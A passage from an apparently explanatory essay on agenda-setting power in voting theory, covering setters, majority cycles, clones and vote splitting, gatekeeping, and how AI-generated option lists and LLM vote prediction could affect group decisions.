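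Yet these budgets eventually passed. Ladha and colleagues suggest that more supporters turned out once closure became a real possibility, and that some opponents changed their minds. They cite a Michigan district where an identical budget passed at the second attempt, apparently because more women with school-age children voted. So the right to ask again can help a setter who learns nothing from the first vote. (It is also useful when there is a majority cycle, which the next section covers.)

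A setter who also controls future decisions can punish opponents. Dahm and Glazer (2012), in *How An Agenda Setter Induces Legislators to Adopt Policies They Oppose*, argue that Romer and Rosenthal underestimate the setter's power because their model leaves this out. In their example, a setter proposes to tax each of 100 legislators' districts $10,000 and keep the $1 million. Next year the setter will tax them again, but will pay 51 of them $10,001 each. Anyone who votes no this year cannot be among the 51. If the other 99 are voting yes, a legislator who votes no doesn't change the result and loses the chance of being paid. All 100 can therefore vote for a proposal that they all oppose. This works only if the setter can give benefits to some voters and withhold them from others, which a single school budget does not allow.

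### Would predicting votes help the setter?

In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the setter solves an optimisation problem by finding the largest budget that at least half the voters will approve. An operator could give software much the same task. The Habermas Machine already uses predicted votes to select statements, though for a different purpose.

Better predictions could be valuable to a setter. Suppose the reversion point is 30 and the setter thinks the median is equally likely to be 45, 50 or 55. The corresponding limits are 60, 70 and 80, so an error of 5 in predicting the median becomes an error of 10 in the limit. A proposal of 60 always passes. A proposal of 70 fails one time in three, so the average result is about 57, and a proposal of 80 has a lower average still. The setter therefore chooses 60. With perfect predictions, the setter could propose the exact limit each time and get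 70 on average. The median voter would then be no better off than if the proposal had failed.

The setter's uncertainty therefore protects voters. It also leads the setter in Kartik and colleagues' model to offer a range of options. But better predictions could prevent some failed votes, which in Oregon sometimes closed schools for months.

In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) tested how accurately LLMs predict votes by giving them profiles of real voters and asking them to vote as those people would. In US national elections with two options, the models matched people's choices 84.5% of the time on average. They did much worse on a participatory budgeting vote in Aarau, Switzerland, where residents chose among many local projects. There the match was 28% for a survey held before the vote and under 6% for the vote itself. A conventional machine-learning model trained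 on the same kind of information did slightly better than the LLMs.

These figures are only loosely related to what a setter needs. The LLMs, which included GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, are now old, and newer ones may be more accurate. A setter also cares about the total rather than each person's vote, and some individual errors cancel out in the total, though not if they all lean the same way. In Aarau, the LLMs predicted group results much more accurately than individual ballots, especially under voting rules designed to represent groups proportionally.

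Other limitations make the results look too favourable. The researchers were reproducing past votes. Party loyalty makes many votes in a US national election easy to guess, whereas a school budget has no party label. In Aarau, the profiles included people's answers about which kinds of project they preferred, which a setter would have to run a survey to get. Removing those answers reduced accuracy more than removing any other information. Most importantly, the study didn't test whether a model can predict how support falls as a proposal gets more expensive, which a setter needs to know to find the limit.

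The Oregon estimates suggest how precise such a prediction would have to be. If the setter made no error, a first proposal would be expected to get 53.5% of the vote on average. Asking for $50 too much per pupil, about 5% of the average budget, would cut that to 44.6%. A forecast four points too optimistic could therefore turn a narrow win into a defeat.

The same estimates imply that moving from 53.5% to the 50% limit would have gained the average setter only about $20 per pupil, or 2% to 3% of the budget. That is much less than the 14.3% difference linked to a fallback too low to keep the schools open. Those superintendents were experienced, and many held similar votes every year. Prediction software could be more useful to a setter on an unfamiliar question, though it would have fewer past votes to learn from.

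## Controlling the order of votes

Romer and Rosenthal's superintendent makes only one proposal. A committee chair with several options can also decide the order in which members vote on them. Many legislatures vote on two options at a time, drop the loser and set the winner against the next option. If everyone votes *sincerely*, meaning for the option they prefer at each vote, a Condorcet winner wins every vote it takes part in, so the order makes no difference. The order matters when there is a majority cycle.

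### Three voters in a cycle

Suppose a committee of three must choose among A, B and C. The first member ranks them A > B > C, the second B > C > A, and the third C > A > B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever option the committee chooses, a majority would prefer another option.

The chair picks two of the three options for the first vote, and the winner then faces the third. Strategic voters, unlike sincere ones, consider how each vote affects the final outcome.

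| First vote | Held back for the final vote | Result with sincere voters | Result with strategic voters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A against B | C | C | B |
| B against C | A | A | C |
| C against A | B | B | A |

With sincere voters, the chair only has to keep a favourite option for the final vote. If the chair wants A, the committee first votes on B against C. B wins, then loses to A.

Strategic voters can see that A would beat B in the final vote but lose to C, so they treat the first vote as a choice between A and C. The member who likes B best prefers C to A, and so votes for C over B. C wins both votes, although the same order previously led to A.

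The chair can still get A by putting C against A first, then putting the winner against B. A would beat B in the final vote but C would lose to B, so strategic voters treat the first vote as a choice between A and B, and A wins. The chair can also get B or C with a different order, but now needs to know whether members will vote sincerely or strategically. A chair who wants A, ranks C last and wrongly expects sincere voting will get C.

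Legislators seem to differ in how much they vote strategically. *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (Bredereck, Chen and colleagues, 2015) cites research by Enelow and Koehler that found strategic voting in the US Congress, and research by Rasch that found successful strategic voting to be very rare in Norway's parliament.

Some systems, such as the Habermas Machine, have no order to control, because participants rank all the displayed options at once.

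### Cycles in more than one dimension

Three people's rankings could form a cycle by bad luck, but cycles are normal when policies differ in more than one way. In 1967 the economist Charles Plott worked out how special the exceptions are.

Suppose five councillors must decide how much to spend on buses and how much on libraries, and each prefers proposals closer to their favourite combination. One wants to spend 50 on each. For that policy to beat all others, the other four must form two pairs, with the members of each pair on exactly opposite sides of it. For example, two might want to spend 50 on libraries but disagree about buses, with one wanting 20 and the other 80, while the other two want to spend 50 on buses and disagree in the same way about libraries. Any change then moves the policy closer to what at most one member of each pair wants, and the councillor in the middle opposes it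 too, so the change loses by at least three votes to two.

Suppose the councillor who wanted 50 for buses and 80 for libraries now wants 55 for buses. This small change breaks the symmetry. A proposal to spend 51 on buses and 49.9 on libraries beats 50 and 50 by three votes to two, so 50 and 50 is not a Condorcet winner, and neither is any other policy.

In 1976 Richard McKelvey proved that a series of proposals can lead from any policy to any other, with a majority preferring each proposal to the one before. This holds if voters judge policies by their distance from an ideal policy, there are at least two dimensions, and no policy beats all the others. In 1978 Norman Schofield extended this kind of result to a much wider class of smooth preferences, given enough dimensions, and showed when the path can be continuous rather than a series of jumps. Jeffrey Banks later corrected some of Schofield's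 proofs. These results are known as the chaos theorems.

McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, needed only continuous preferences and no two voters whose preferences coincide locally. The path can even end at a policy that every voter likes less than some available alternative. A simple case with money shows how. Suppose three districts each receive $30,000 from a fund of $90,000. The chair can spend whatever the districts do not receive, and makes three proposals. The amounts are in thousands of dollars:

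| | District 1 | District 2 | District 3 | Chair | Districts that gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 | |
| First proposal | 31 | 31 | 0 | 28 | 1 and 2 |
| Second proposal | 32 | 0 | 1 | 57 | 1 and 3 |
| Third proposal | 0 | 1 | 2 | 87 | 2 and 3 |

If the districts' representatives vote sincerely, each proposal passes by two votes to one. The districts end up with $3,000 between them.

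The chaos theorems show that such paths exist, but votes need not follow them. Someone has to find the path and have the right to propose every step. Some outcomes are also much harder to reach than others. Feld, Grofman and Miller, in *Limits on Agenda Control*, measure this difficulty with the *yolk*. In two dimensions, a median line has no more than half the voters strictly on either side of it, and the yolk is the smallest circle that touches every such line. If Plott's condition holds, all the median lines meet at one point and the yolk is that single point. The smaller the yolk, the harder it is for a setter to control the result. Moving policy towards the centre is much easier than moving it away, so Feld and colleagues expect most realistic agendas to end near the centre.

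### How foresight limits the setter

The chair in the money example relied on voters who did not look ahead. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, use an example with four policies to show what changes when they do. The current policy is Z. The setter likes W best, then X, then Y, and likes Z least. The three voters rank the policies as follows:

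| Voter | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Z | W | X | Y |
| 2 | X | Y | Z | W |
| 3 | Y | Z | W | X |

All three voters prefer Z to W. But majorities prefer Y to Z, X to Y, and W to X, so if the voters vote sincerely, a setter can move them from Z to W by proposing Y, X and W in turn.

Suppose instead that the voters are strategic and the setter must announce the whole list in advance. With the same list, they accept Y and then reject X, because they know that X would lose to W. The setter does better by proposing X first and Y second. A majority prefers Z to X, but rejecting X would lead to Y, which a majority likes less than X. So the voters accept X and then reject Y.

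The setter cannot get W with any fixed list of this kind because Z *covers* W, meaning that a majority prefers Z to W and any policy that beats Z also beats W. Here only Y beats Z, and Y also beats W. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast showed in 1984 that when voters are strategic, a setter with a fixed list of amendments can reach only policies that the starting policy does not cover. The *uncovered set* consists of the policies that no other policy covers.

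This limit can be tight. McKelvey found in 1986 that if voters' favourite policies are close together and the current policy lies among them, the setter can move the result only a short distance. Strategic voting therefore seemed to solve much of the problem the chaos theorems had raised.

Ordeshook and Schwartz (1987), in *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, objected that this result depends on one type of agenda, in which each vote is between the surviving option and the next amendment. Congressional and committee agendas often have a different structure. A setter who can use everything that common parliamentary practice permits has more influence, even over strategic voters.

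Suppose the setter in the four-policy example uses a procedure that ends as soon as a proposal passes, and announces that the voters will consider W, then X, then Y. If they reached Y, it would pass, because a majority prefers it to Z. They would therefore accept X to avoid Y, and accept W to avoid X. W passes in the first vote, although every voter would rather have kept Z.

### Choosing the next proposal after each vote

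Real setters do not always announce their proposals in advance. A party leader can wait for the result of one vote before deciding what to propose next. This flexibility should help the setter, but it also makes threats less believable. In the example with a fixed list, voters accepted X because they knew Y would follow if they refused. A setter who is free to change the list cannot always convince voters that Y will follow.

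Ali and colleagues analyse which effect matters more. In their model, only the setter can make proposals, over a known number of rounds. In each round, voters choose between the setter's proposal and the current default, and the winner becomes the next default. The winner of the last round takes effect. Everyone takes later rounds into account when making decisions, and the setter cannot promise to make or withhold a later proposal.

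With three rounds, the setter in the four-policy example gets W by proposing Y, then X, then W. Working backward from the last round shows why. In that round, the setter proposes the policy they like best among those that beat the default. That policy is Y if the default is Z, X if the default is Y, and W if the default is X.

In the second round, the default is Y and the proposal is X. If X passes, the final outcome is W. If it fails, Y stays the default and the final outcome is X. Voters 1 and 3 prefer W to X, so they pass X. In the first round, passing Y therefore ends with W, while rejecting it leaves Z as the default with two rounds to go and ends with X, so voters 1 and 3 vote for Y too.

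They both prefer Z to W, but they cannot keep Z. If all three voters agreed to reject every proposal, the setter would propose Y in the last round, and voters 2 and 3 would break the agreement because they prefer Y to Z.

The general result depends on a condition the paper calls *manipulability*. A choice is manipulable if, for every policy except the setter's favourite, there is another policy that both the setter and a majority of voters prefer to it. If the condition holds and there are enough rounds, the setter gets their favourite policy from any starting point. If it fails, the setter cannot get it from some starting points. With a finite list of policies and no ties in anyone's preferences, one round fewer than the number of policies is enough. If policies vary continuously, the setter may not reach their favourite exactly, but can get as close to it as they like given enough rounds.

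Manipulability fails in the one-dimensional spending example from the previous section. From a fallback of 30, a setter who wanted 90 could get only 70. More rounds would not help, because any increase from 70 would lose the median voter and the two below. With two dimensions, manipulability fails whenever the setter's favourite policy lies outside the area spanned by the voters' favourites. With three or more dimensions and preferences based on distance, it almost always holds, even if the voters largely agree and the setter wants something very different. A setter can therefore gain by adding another issue to the decision.

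The condition also holds when people are dividing money. In that case, three rounds are enough under any rule that requires at most a two-thirds majority. Looking ahead would not protect the three districts. Districts 2 and 3 each began with $30,000. If the districts reject the first proposal, two rounds remain, and the same pattern of offers leaves District 2 with nothing and District 3 with $1,000. If they accept it, District 2 eventually gets $1,000 and District 3 gets $2,000, so both vote yes.

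The model gives the setter several advantages that a real setter might lack. Only the setter can make proposals, and giving even one councillor the right to move "keep the current split and end the debate" could upset the result. Voters cannot form binding blocs, and Ali and colleagues leave open how much blocs would help voters. The setter also knows everyone's preferences.

The setter also needs a deadline. If voting could continue indefinitely, the setter in the four-policy example would get only Y. Voters would refuse to move from Y to X because they would know the setter would then propose W. More generally, a setter with unlimited rounds does no better than one who can make a single proposal. A setter therefore wants several rounds followed by a firm deadline, and may benefit from inventing one.

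If the procedure allows a long series of proposals before a real deadline, an LLM makes such a series more practical because it can write a new version between votes.

### The flying club and laboratory committees

In the 1970s Michael Levine and Charles Plott tried to steer a decision by a large flying club they belonged to. The club was about to vote on the size and composition of its fleet. Levine and Plott had their own preferences about the aircraft and helped prepare the agenda, which divided the decision into a series of votes. Each vote narrowed the set of possible fleets.

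Levine and Plott expected most members to use simple rules when choosing between two sets of fleets. A member might support the set that contained their favourite, avoid the set that contained their least favourite, or pick the set that looked better on average. Someone who knows roughly how members rank the fleets and how many use each rule can predict the result of a particular series of questions. They chose a series that they expected to lead to the fleet they wanted, and the club chose that fleet. They published their account in 1977.

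One meeting cannot show that the agenda caused the result, because members might have chosen the same aircraft anyway. Levine and Plott therefore also ran laboratory experiments in which participants' payments depended on what their group chose. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, Plott and Levine (1978) concluded that controlling only the agenda can control a group's decision "within a range of circumstances", though they did not yet know how wide that range was.

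A later laboratory experiment suggests that committees may do little to punish a chair who uses this power. In *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, Fischbacher and Schudy had committees vote on a known series of yes-or-no proposals. Members traded votes, which favoured the early proposals, and chairs who could choose the order did so to suit themselves. The other members punished them only weakly, because chairs returned favours more often than ordinary members did. The chairs' advantage came from vote trading and did not require the kind of cycle in the ABC example.

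### Computing a winning order

Bredereck and colleagues show that a setter who knows the rankings of sincere voters can efficiently find an order of votes that gives the desired result, if one exists. This holds even though ten options can come up in more than 3.6 million different orders.

Legislatures commonly use one of two voting procedures. Britain, Sweden, Finland, Switzerland and the US Congress use the *amendment procedure*, in which members vote between two options at a time and the winner faces the next option on the list. Many other European parliaments, including those of Germany, France and Spain, use the *successive procedure*, in which members vote on the options one at a time and stop when a majority accepts one. Under the successive procedure, a sincere voter accepts an option only if they prefer it to every option still to come.

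The successive procedure can defeat even a Condorcet winner. Suppose three councillors have these views on the railway site:

| Councillor | Best | Second | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Park | Lease | Sale |
| 2 | Lease | Park | Sale |
| 3 | Sale | Park | Lease |

The park would beat either the lease or the sale by two votes to one. But if the park comes up first, only Councillor 1 votes for it, because the others are still hoping for their favourites. The lease then beats the sale. This time the park was on the menu but lost because it came up too early. With sincere voters, a Condorcet winner is certain to win only if it comes up last or second to last.

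To find a winning order under the successive procedure, an algorithm puts the setter's preferred option last and fills the order from back to front. At each step, it adds an option that no majority prefers to all the options behind it. If options remain but none qualifies, no order will work. The running time grows roughly with the number of voters times the square of the number of options. For 100 voters and 60 options, that is around 360,000 basic steps, which an ordinary computer can do in well under a second. Finding an order under the amendment procedure takes somewhat longer but is still easy.

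The problem is harder when the setter knows only part of each voter's ranking. Deciding whether a given option could possibly win is then NP-complete under both procedures, so no known method is fast in every case, although the problem is manageable with few options. The setter's main obstacle is therefore learning what voters want. An operator that collects or predicts complete rankings, as the Habermas Machine does, would have the information the algorithm needs. Any predictions would have to be accurate, since one wrong ranking can reverse a close vote.

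But there may be no useful order to find. Bredereck and colleagues tested 135 sets of real rankings from PrefLib, a public collection donated by researchers. They calculated what share of the options, leaving out one winner, could be made to win by changing the order:

| Number of options | Sets of rankings | Successive procedure | Amendment procedure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 or 4 | 108 | 15.7% | 0% |
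| 5 or more | 27 | 8.1% | 3.5% |

The zero means that each of the 108 smaller sets had a Condorcet winner. This is good evidence that cycles are uncommon in ordinary collections of preferences, and that a setter who controls only the order will often have little power under the amendment procedure. However, PrefLib is a general collection rather than a sample of parliamentary votes. The options in the test were also fixed, whereas the chair in the money example could write new proposals to create the cycle.

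### Why legislatures look stable

Legislatures usually don't keep reversing their decisions, which is puzzling if majorities can lead almost anywhere. In *Why so much stability*, Tullock (1981) asked economists and political scientists to explain this. His own answer emphasised vote trading, in which members support one another's projects. A common objection is that such deals are hard to enforce, because a member who already has what they wanted may not keep their side of the bargain, and the others cannot appeal to a court.

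Another answer is that legislatures restrict what members can propose. A committee may have sole responsibility for a subject, amendments may have to concern the bill under discussion, and the rules may forbid members to reopen a question. A policy can then last even though a majority would prefer some alternative, because nobody can bring that alternative to a vote. Political scientists call this a *structure-induced equilibrium*. Shepsle and Weingast (2012), in *Why so much stability*, distinguish between cycles in preferences and cycles in voting. Members can have cyclic preferences for years without the legislature passing a series of policies that leads back to the first.

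A stable outcome is weak evidence that agenda setters lack power. The rules that prevent endless voting often do so by giving a committee or chair control over proposals. In the model of Ali and colleagues, policy also stops changing once the setter has what they want. An observer who saw only the final result could mistake it for a settled majority view.

William Riker objected in 1980 that a majority that dislikes a result could try to change the procedure that produced it, so the rules themselves need an explanation. Part of the reply is that changing or suspending rules often takes more than a simple majority, and that members who challenge the people in charge risk punishment if they fail.

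Some rules limit the setter directly. If the final vote must be against the status quo, the setter in the four-policy example cannot get W, because all three voters prefer Z to W. In the money example, the chair would have to leave two districts with more than $30,000 each, and so could keep at most $28,000 instead of $87,000. But the rule works only if the chair cannot reopen the question. Once a split of $31,000, $31,000 and $0 has become law, it is the new status quo, and the chair can start again from there.

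## Choosing which options appear on the list

A chair who controls only the order of votes usually needs a majority cycle or a vulnerable procedure to change the outcome, but a setter who chooses which options appear needs neither. The simplest method is to leave out the option that would win, such as the park. Adding an option that loses can also change the outcome.

### One transit option or two

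Suppose 100 voters must choose a transport policy. Fifty-five want public transit and 45 want roads, so transit wins a two-option vote. Now suppose the setter lists bus and rail separately, and 30 transit supporters like bus best while 25 like rail best. Roads wins with 45 votes under *plurality voting*, where each voter picks one option and the largest total wins. The voters' preferences haven't changed, and 55 of them still think roads is the worst choice.

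Other voting rules use more of each voter's ranking. Suppose 25 of the road supporters prefer bus to rail and the other 20 prefer rail to bus.

*Instant runoff* eliminates the option with the fewest first choices and transfers those votes to each voter's next choice. Rail goes out first, its 25 votes move to bus, and bus wins. The *Borda count* gives an option one point each time a voter ranks another option below it, and bus wins again. Bus also wins under any Condorcet method, because it beats both rail and roads head to head.

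Suppose the setter then adds a second road scheme, slightly worse than the first, and every voter ranks it just below the first.

| Rule | Bus, rail, roads | After adding the worse road scheme |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plurality | Roads (45; bus 30, rail 25) | Roads, with the same votes |
| Instant runoff | Bus, 55–45 in the last round | Bus, 55–45 in the last round |
| Borda | Bus (110; rail 100, roads 90) | Original road scheme (190; bus 165, rail 155) |
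| Condorcet | Bus, 55–45 against each rival | Bus still beats every rival |

The Borda result changes because all 100 voters rank the original road scheme above the new one, which gives it 100 extra points, while bus and rail each gain only 55, from the transit supporters. A setter who wants roads should therefore split transit under plurality but add an inferior copy of the road scheme under Borda.

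### Clones

The economist Nicolaus Tideman discovered vote splitting at age 12, when he ran for class treasurer against a girl called Michelle. He nominated Michelle's best friend, Charlotte, and won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11. Tideman (1987) uses the story to introduce a test for voting rules in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*.

A group of options are *clones* if no voter ranks an outside option between them or level with any of them. Bus and rail are clones in the transport example. A rule is *independent of clones* if removing one clone never changes whether the winner comes from that group, and never changes which outside option wins. Plurality and Borda fail this test. Instant runoff passes because when a clone is eliminated, its votes go to another clone if any remain.

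Approval voting, in which people vote for as many options as they like, avoids the split if transit supporters approve both bus and rail, but roads wins again if they approve only their favourite.

A rule can pass the test and still pick the wrong clone. If all 45 road supporters preferred rail to bus, rail would beat bus 70–30 and roads 55–45, but instant runoff would still eliminate rail first and choose bus. Tideman considered this a serious shortcoming and proposed *ranked pairs*, which accepts head-to-head results in order from the largest majority to the smallest and skips any that would complete a cycle. It always picks the Condorcet winner if there is one. *Complete independence of clones in the ranked pairs rule* (Zavist and Tideman, 1989) added a tie-breaking rule that makes the method fully independent of clones. The Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses, also passes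 the test.

Real options are rarely perfect clones, because in a large electorate somebody will rank another option between them. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) measures how close two options are to being clones by the share of voters who separate them. In the worst case, with four or more options, instant runoff, ranked pairs and Schulze can all fail to be independent of near-clones, even if that share is tiny. But in data from Scottish local elections, deliberation experiments and figure-skating competitions, the closer two candidates were to being clones, the less likely removing one was to change the winner. This was especially true under rules that are independent of perfect clones.

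### How hard is it to find the right list?

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1992) studied list-making as a computing problem in *How Hard Is It to Control an Election?* In their model, the chair knows every voter's ranking, expects sincere voting and wants a particular option to win. The chair can either add options from a pool of possible spoilers or delete a limited number of existing ones.

A voting rule is *immune* if the chair can never make a losing option win by adding or deleting other options. If the chair sometimes can, the rule is *vulnerable* when a fast method always finds a change that works, and *resistant* when the problem is NP-complete. Plurality is resistant to both adding and deleting. Condorcet voting is immune to adding. It is vulnerable to deleting because the chair only has to delete every option that beats the chair's favourite.

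Plurality is harder to control because a spoiler can take votes from several options at once. In an example from the paper's proof, the chair's favourite has 18 votes, the leader has 26 and a third option has 15. Each of five possible spoilers would take one vote from the favourite, one from the leader, and some of another nine votes that now go to the leader. The chair must draw away all nine but can add only two spoilers, because one more would reduce the favourite to 15 votes, tying it with the third option. Only one of the ten possible pairs works, leaving the favourite with 16 votes and both rivals with 15.

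Checking ten pairs is easy, but the number of possible combinations doubles with each extra spoiler, so trying every combination of hundreds of spoilers would be impossible. A council picking three proposals from sixty has only 34,220 possible lists, and a computer that knew the rankings could count the votes for all of them in seconds. Bartholdi and colleagues acknowledged that computational hardness is no guarantee of protection in small elections, and that it describes the worst cases rather than typical ones. Yang (2025), in *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners*, adds that researchers have often solved such hard problems efficiently in experiments on practical examples. As with the order of votes, learning the rankings is harder for the setter than calculating which choice to make.

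Yang applied the same questions to parliaments, where a setter may decide which motions and bills are eligible for a vote. Working out which options to add or delete is easy under the amendment procedure but hard in general under the successive procedure. However, the successive procedure is more vulnerable to control of the order, so neither procedure is safer in both respects.

Condorcet voting's immunity to added options also depends on allowing an election to have no winner. Bartholdi and colleagues' version names no winner when there is a cycle, but a real legislature needs a result. With the nine voters who preferred A to B by 7–2, B to C by 6–3 and C to A by 5–4, C wins if only A and C are on the list. Adding B creates a cycle, and the Schulze method then chooses A. Independence of clones does not prevent this change, because B is not a clone of either option.

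Sometimes a setter only wants to stop one option, a problem that *Anyone but Him* studies separately. Under a Condorcet method, deleting other options cannot stop a Condorcet winner, because that winner still beats everything left on the list. The setter would have to add an option that beats it, possibly creating a cycle, or keep it from reaching a vote.

### Options that nobody can withdraw

In an ordinary election, candidates can avoid vote splitting by withdrawing. Rail's backers prefer bus to roads, so under plurality they gain by withdrawing rail and letting bus win 55–45. Political parties often prevent such splits by nominating only one candidate, though Tideman notes that this denies the wider electorate a choice between similar candidates.

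In 2001, Bhaskar Dutta, Matthew Jackson and Michel Le Breton studied *strategic candidacy*, the decision to enter or leave a race to affect who wins. A voting rule is *candidate stable* if no candidate can ever get a result they prefer by withdrawing when all the others are running. According to *Necessary President in Elections with Parties* (2026), their main finding is that if the candidates are not also voters, only dictatorial rules, under which one voter always decides, are candidate stable. The theorem applies to rules that choose any candidate everyone ranks first.

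In the nine-voter example, B cannot win, but its sponsor can decide whether A or C wins by keeping B in the race or withdrawing it. A different voting rule would change which sponsors have this power, and the theorem implies that no acceptable rule removes it in every case.

An AI-generated option may have no sponsor. If a model writes both a bus plan and a rail plan, neither has a campaign team that can foresee a split in the transit vote and withdraw its plan. Transit supporters could still agree to vote for bus, but only the setter can remove rail from the list. Sponsors have some influence over the result when they can withdraw their options, and an AI-generated menu can transfer that influence to the operator.

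### Padded lists

A setter can also surround a preferred option with others that hardly anyone would accept. In an extract from his memoir *White House Years* printed in Time's *Special Section*, Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that a government department forced to offer choices will typically present "two absurd alternatives as straw men bracketing its preferred option". Since the preferred option usually came in the middle, a president who knew nothing could satisfy every department by always choosing Option Two.

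Kissinger was competing with those departments for influence, so he was not a neutral witness. According to The New York Review of Books, his aide Morton Halperin designed a new decision-making system to give the president real alternatives, but Kissinger dominated it and its policy reviews became "empty formalities".

A later president, Barack Obama, made the same complaint after asking for a range of options on Afghanistan in 2009. *Woodward*, a post on the blog Outside the Beltway, quotes the journalist Bob Woodward's account of the four he received. Everyone acknowledged that two were not feasible, and the other two were variations on sending 40,000 more troops. "You have given me one option," Obama told his advisers. Vice President Joe Biden and General James Cartwright had developed a plan for 20,000 troops, but Admiral Mike Mullen, the country's most senior officer, did not want to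 present it. Mullen later said he "didn't see any other path", so he may have considered the list honest. Unlike voters in a referendum, Obama could question his advisers and ask for more options.

Extra options that everyone can see are absurd often only disguise a single offer, but they can change the result if voters have no way to reject the whole list. On the five-voter spending line, a setter making one offer against a reversion point of 30 could get at most 70. Suppose the setter instead lists 5, 90 and 200, and the voters must choose one. The median voter, at 50, is 45 away from 5 and 40 away from 90, so 90 wins by three votes to two. The option of spending 5 has the same effect as a bad reversion point, even though the real one is much closer to the median voter's position.

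This calculation assumes that the extra options do not change anyone's preferences. However, adding options may also make the middle one look more attractive. This effect acts on individual choosers, so it belongs with the effects of how options are ordered and described.

An AI system could pad a list without anyone intending it. If an official asks for exactly three options and the model finds only one workable plan, it may fill the other two places with weak ones. One way to check for padding is to count how many options a substantial number of voters would prefer to the fallback.

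### Near-duplicates in AI-generated lists

In the transport example, the software that merges similar proposals can determine the result of the election, even if the person who chose its similarity setting never thought about transport. Transit wins a plurality vote if the software combines bus and rail into one transit option, but roads wins if it keeps them separate.

Such software usually compares what the texts mean, but whether options are clones depends on how voters rank them. Two rail plans could be almost identical yet not be clones, because one includes a large fare increase that many voters would reject. A bus plan and a rail plan could be clones even if they describe quite different vehicles and routes.

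Merging options that are not quite clones can also go wrong. Suppose six of the 30 bus supporters prefer roads to rail. Bus still beats roads 55–45, but rail now loses 49–51. If the software merges the two transit plans, the merged option will beat roads with the bus plan's text but lose with the rail plan's.

An operator could ask a sample of voters to rank a trial list and calculate Delemazure's measure, instead of relying on text alone. Here only 6% of voters rank another option between bus and rail. In a list of ten options, 80% of voters separate the average pair this way, so a figure as low as 6% would be strong evidence that two options are near-clones. Even then, the operator should check which version loses support.

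A council could also vote first between transit and roads, then between bus and rail. *Cloning in Elections* (2014) describes *composition consistency*, a demanding property under which this two-stage vote gives the same result as a single vote on every version. Someone must still decide which options belong together in the two-stage vote.

Tideman needed a real classmate to split Michelle's vote, but an LLM can write ten more transit plans in seconds to split the transit vote. If 55 transit supporters divide evenly among eleven plans, each plan gets five votes, and a road scheme needs only six to win. Voters could avoid this by agreeing on one plan, but that is harder with eleven similar plans and no polls to show which is ahead.

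Duplicates can also affect the scoring step, before voters see anything. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that near-duplicates are inherent to generated language. It also shows that the standard way to train a scoring model, by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to many people's pooled comparisons, behaves like a Borda count. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) gives cases in which near-duplicates distort the results of this training. The Habermas Machine is less exposed because it keeps each person's predicted ranking separate. However, its sixteen statements are unlikely to be perfect clones, so the Schulze method cannot guarantee that near-duplicates have no effect.

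Random errors in the scores give duplicates another advantage. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) studies websites that rank AI models by people's votes, and finds that a company can benefit from entering identical or nearly identical models. The same applies to a shortlist of policies. If two proposals are equally good and their scores contain independent random errors, each has a 50% chance of coming first. If one proposal appears in three versions, each with its own error, the chance that one of those versions comes first rises to 75%. The advantage is smaller if the scoring model makes similar errors on similar texts.

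Plurality ballots record only first choices, so an observer may be unable to tell afterwards whether duplicates changed the result. The same 45–30–25 count could also arise if every bus supporter preferred roads to rail and every rail supporter preferred roads to bus. Roads would then be the Condorcet winner, and deleting either transit plan would increase its lead.

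## Keeping proposals from reaching a vote

A setter who prefers the status quo can keep it by preventing a vote. Political scientists call the power to get a proposal voted on *positive agenda power*, and the power to block a vote on one *negative agenda power*. *Gatekeeping* is the use of negative agenda power. A committee chair who never schedules a debate on the park keeps the railway site as it is without persuading or outvoting anyone.

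### What a gatekeeper blocks

Suppose a committee chair on the five-voter spending line wants to spend 70 and decides whether the council considers the budget. Any member may amend a bill that reaches the floor. Even if the chair sends out a bill for 70, somebody will propose 50, which beats every other figure. The chair can therefore choose only between the status quo and 50.

The chair's favourite, 70, is 20 away from 50, so the chair prefers any status quo between 50 and 90 to 50 and blocks change. In general, if the gatekeeper's favourite *g* is above the median *m*, the gatekeeper blocks change when the status quo is between *m* and 2*g* − *m*. Arthur Denzau and Robert Mackay published this model in 1983.

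The table compares the chair with Romer and Rosenthal's setter, who also wants 70.

| Status quo | Result with a gatekeeper and open rule | Result with a setter and closed rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 50 | 70 |
| 60 | 60 (blocked) | 60 |
| 85 | 85 (blocked) | 70 |
| 95 | 50 | 70 |

When the status quo is 85, the chair and four of the five voters prefer 70. But the chair cannot trust members not to amend a proposal of 70, so the chair keeps it from a vote and the policy stays at 85. In this case, the median voter would be better off without the right to amend.

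Members of the US House of Representatives often lack the right to offer floor amendments. House Rules Committee Democrats (2025) counted the rules that the Republican majority had issued in the current Congress and found that more than eight in ten allowed no floor amendments. The count comes from the majority's opponents, but anyone can check it against the public rules. House leaders can therefore often choose between blocking a bill and bringing it to the floor with no amendments allowed.

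### How often the majority party loses

Political scientists test for gatekeeping by counting *rolls*, votes in which a bill passes although most of a party's members oppose it. Suppose the voters at 50, 65 and 80 form the majority party, and the status quo is 60. If a bill setting spending at 50 reaches the floor, the voters at 20, 35 and 50 pass it and roll the majority party. A party that controls access to the floor and follows its median member, at 65, would block this bill. It would still allow a vote on a bill raising spending from 30 to 50, which would roll the minority party.

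Cox and McCubbins, in *Setting the Agenda* (2005), argue that the House majority has controlled which proposals reach the floor since it adopted Speaker Thomas Reed's rules in 1890. Their main evidence is that the majority party is rarely rolled on final passage, meaning that bills rarely pass when most of its members vote against them. The political scientists Shor and Kistner report that the Republican majority in the Texas legislature is rolled on about 1 in 20 floor votes, which they treat as a sign of incomplete control.

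Cox and McCubbins also argue that a party can change the overall result by choosing which issues come to a vote, even if a floor majority can always pull the bills that do come to a vote back to the median.

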